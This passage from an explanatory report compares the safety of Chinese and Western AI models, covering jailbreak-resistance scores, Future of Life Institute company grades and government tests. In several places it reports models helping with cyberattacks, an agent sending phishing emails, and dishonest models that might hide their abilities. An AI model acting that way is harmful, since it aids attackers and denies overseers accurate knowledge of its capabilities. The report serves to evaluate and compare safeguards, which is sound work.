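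Concordia also tested the models against 31 kinds of jailbreak. Only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them, and only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models did so consistently. Google's models did not, so inconsistent resistance was not limited to Chinese models.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The finding describes frontier models in general and doesn't show whether Chinese models were catching up. In August, Concordia reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. It had launched a second version of its platform in July, so a change of method may account for some of the increase.

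One reason for the split may be that refusals are easier to measure. A tester can ask for help with a crime and count the refusals, but there is no equally simple test of whether a model would escape human control. Concordia treats dishonesty as one warning sign, because a dishonest model could hide its abilities. In its first report, 30 percent of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty, and only four scored above 80. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, but warns that even a perfect score would not show that the model could succeed or would try.

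Concordia has an interest in showing Chinese progress, but it also has a reason to stress bad results, because it wants developers to take catastrophic risks seriously. It ranked GPT and Claude above the Chinese models, which suggests that it isn't simply defending Chinese companies.

### How reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index rates companies as well as models. For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

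| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Current harms, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.62 | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | D- | F |
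| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Zhipu closed a little of the gap with Anthropic over the year, from 2.02 points to 1.78, and DeepSeek barely moved. Both companies had a D in the edition between these two, but Zhipu has since slipped to a D- and DeepSeek to an F, so the trend is not steady. In 2026 the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so small changes in the scores mean little.

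The last two columns are more informative. "Current harms" covers how models perform on public safety benchmarks, and matters such as privacy and watermarks. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in this column, and the institute called Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. "Risk assessment" covers how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it lets outsiders test too, and all three Chinese companies failed it. Zhipu's and Alibaba's models seem to behave better than the companies' published safety work would suggest, whereas sceptics of Chinese pledges expect the documents to look better than the practice.

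Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk. This stance probably lowers every company's grades more than it favours any one country. The institute calls poor safety "a global problem, not a regional one", and the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French.

Western safety documents are weak too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated 12 developers' frameworks and found that a company adopting the best practices of all its peers would score only 54 percent, and that the median company scored a third of that.

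### Why the figures are hard to compare

Open weights complicate comparisons between Chinese and American models. A company that runs its own model can add filters, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, and improve them after release. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the published model on hardware it controlled, so the test did not include any filters on DeepSeek's own website. Testers normally reach a closed American model through the company's service, which includes its filters. The comparison may therefore make the Chinese model look worse than the chatbot that people in China use.

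A good score for an open-weight model can also mislead. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only against prompt-based jailbreaks, and warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The score applies to the model as Zhipu published it, but an attacker may use an altered copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that openness can support transparency and innovation, but says openness also makes it harder to control how people change and use a model.

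Companies also choose different tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of which are not public. Those tests measured only capability, so they don't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses of 2025.

A better measure of safeguards would be how much it costs to break them. FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, estimated this for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no jailbreak that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four differed more than a hundredfold. All four models are American, so the leaderboard shows how much Western safeguards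 vary but not how Chinese ones compare.

Outsiders can't distinguish unpublished testing from no testing. DeepSeek reportedly tests for self-replication but doesn't publish the results, so outside reviewers can't give it credit for them. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when a company publishes something, outsiders can't tell whether it softened or withheld bad findings. The Future of Life Institute's grades also partly measure companies' willingness to answer its survey. Governments withhold results too. UK AISI has mostly shared its findings within government and with the companies concerned.

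Testers' access is also unequal. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 without either company's involvement, but tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers. A developer that works with testers can explain odd results or share information that a downloaded model doesn't contain.

Experts in China also see the problem. The Chinese-led study for the World Internet Conference calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". For now, outside testers depend heavily on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. In October 2026 Concordia AI said that China's new export controls on AI would not end this practice.

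### Open release, money, lateness or politics?

Open release does not seem to explain DeepSeek's poor results in 2025, because gpt-oss, one of the four American models CAISI tested, is also open-weight and apparently did much better. CAISI's summary does not give its score separately, but if the 8 percent is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused everything, compared with DeepSeek's 94 percent. Concordia similarly found that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, though the open-weight models did worse in biology.

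The French company Mistral, however, received a lower grade for current harms than any of the three Chinese companies, and it also publishes the weights of many of its models. Open-weight developers can evidently train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some in both China and the West haven't done it well.

Money may explain part of the difference. According to CAISI, Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, much less than its main American rivals. But Meta and xAI are well funded, and they got a D- and an F for current harms.

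Chinese safeguards could also simply lag behind American ones. If the lag were eight months, as it is for capability, a Chinese model from July 2026 should have roughly the safeguards of an American model from late 2025. The American models that CAISI tested in September 2025 refused most malicious requests even when jailbroken, whereas Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without a jailbreak. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but K3 seems to be more than eight months behind, though GLM-5.2 may be closer.

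China's political system most clearly explains the Party narratives in the models' output, because China has rules on political content. No similar rule explains why an agent running on DeepSeek would send phishing emails. The Party has no reason to want that, because Chinese banks and ministries use Chinese models too.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the strongest case for a political explanation. Remler, a former State Department adviser, assessed models from seven Chinese developers and interviewed dozens of experts. He accepts that any capable model without adequate safeguards is risky, but argues that the greatest risks come from a party-state that can make any company serve its purposes. He reports that ideological alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model".

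Much of Remler's argument is about what the Chinese state might do with AI, for example in surveillance or war. Tests of which requests a chatbot refuses can't settle that question, because the Party could order the developer to remove even excellent safeguards so that the model could help the army.

Remler's use of the tests is less convincing. *Red Lines* applies CAISI's figure of 12 times to "DeepSeek-based agents" in general, but CAISI measured it on a model that was a year old by then, and DeepSeek had since released V4. Remler is right, though, that a model can be dangerous without being the best. K3 trails the leading American models by a wide margin but can still attack a small company.

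He also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of each advanced Chinese model. These assessments would be more current than the results he had to use, but three days is very little time to assess biological risks carefully.

The political system may also have a weaker, indirect effect if work on political content displaces other safety work. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment. That is plausible, but xAI and Mistral also neglect other dangers, even though they face no political censorship.

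### Did contact with the West change the models?

The non-comparability view predicts models that are strict about politics and lax about other dangers. That describes DeepSeek's models in 2025 fairly well, but GLM-5.2 less well. Zhipu offers some support for the assimilation view, because it has more contact with Western safety researchers than most of its Chinese rivals and seems to have the most robust Chinese open-weight model. But Zhipu is only one company, and its need to reassure investors and foreign customers could also explain the model's robustness.

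Contact has had a clearer effect on the tests than on the developers whose models are tested, who have converged much less. Concordia measures risk largely with benchmarks that Western researchers wrote. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 agents with Inspect, British software that Shanghai AI Laboratory also used. Chinese and Western testers share tools like these mainly because their makers published them for anyone to use.

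Publishing results may work better than talks. In July 2026, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3 would help with cyberattacks. Three months later, Concordia AI reported that the model's developer was curbing such uses. This resembles what happened with the US embassy's air monitor in Beijing.

The timing is consistent with Moonshot responding to the test, but nobody has shown that it was. Moonshot had domestic reasons to be careful. Zhipu was already releasing GLM-5.3 in stages by September, and Concordia reported that month that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and biological risks. Whatever Moonshot changed, it can't alter the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.
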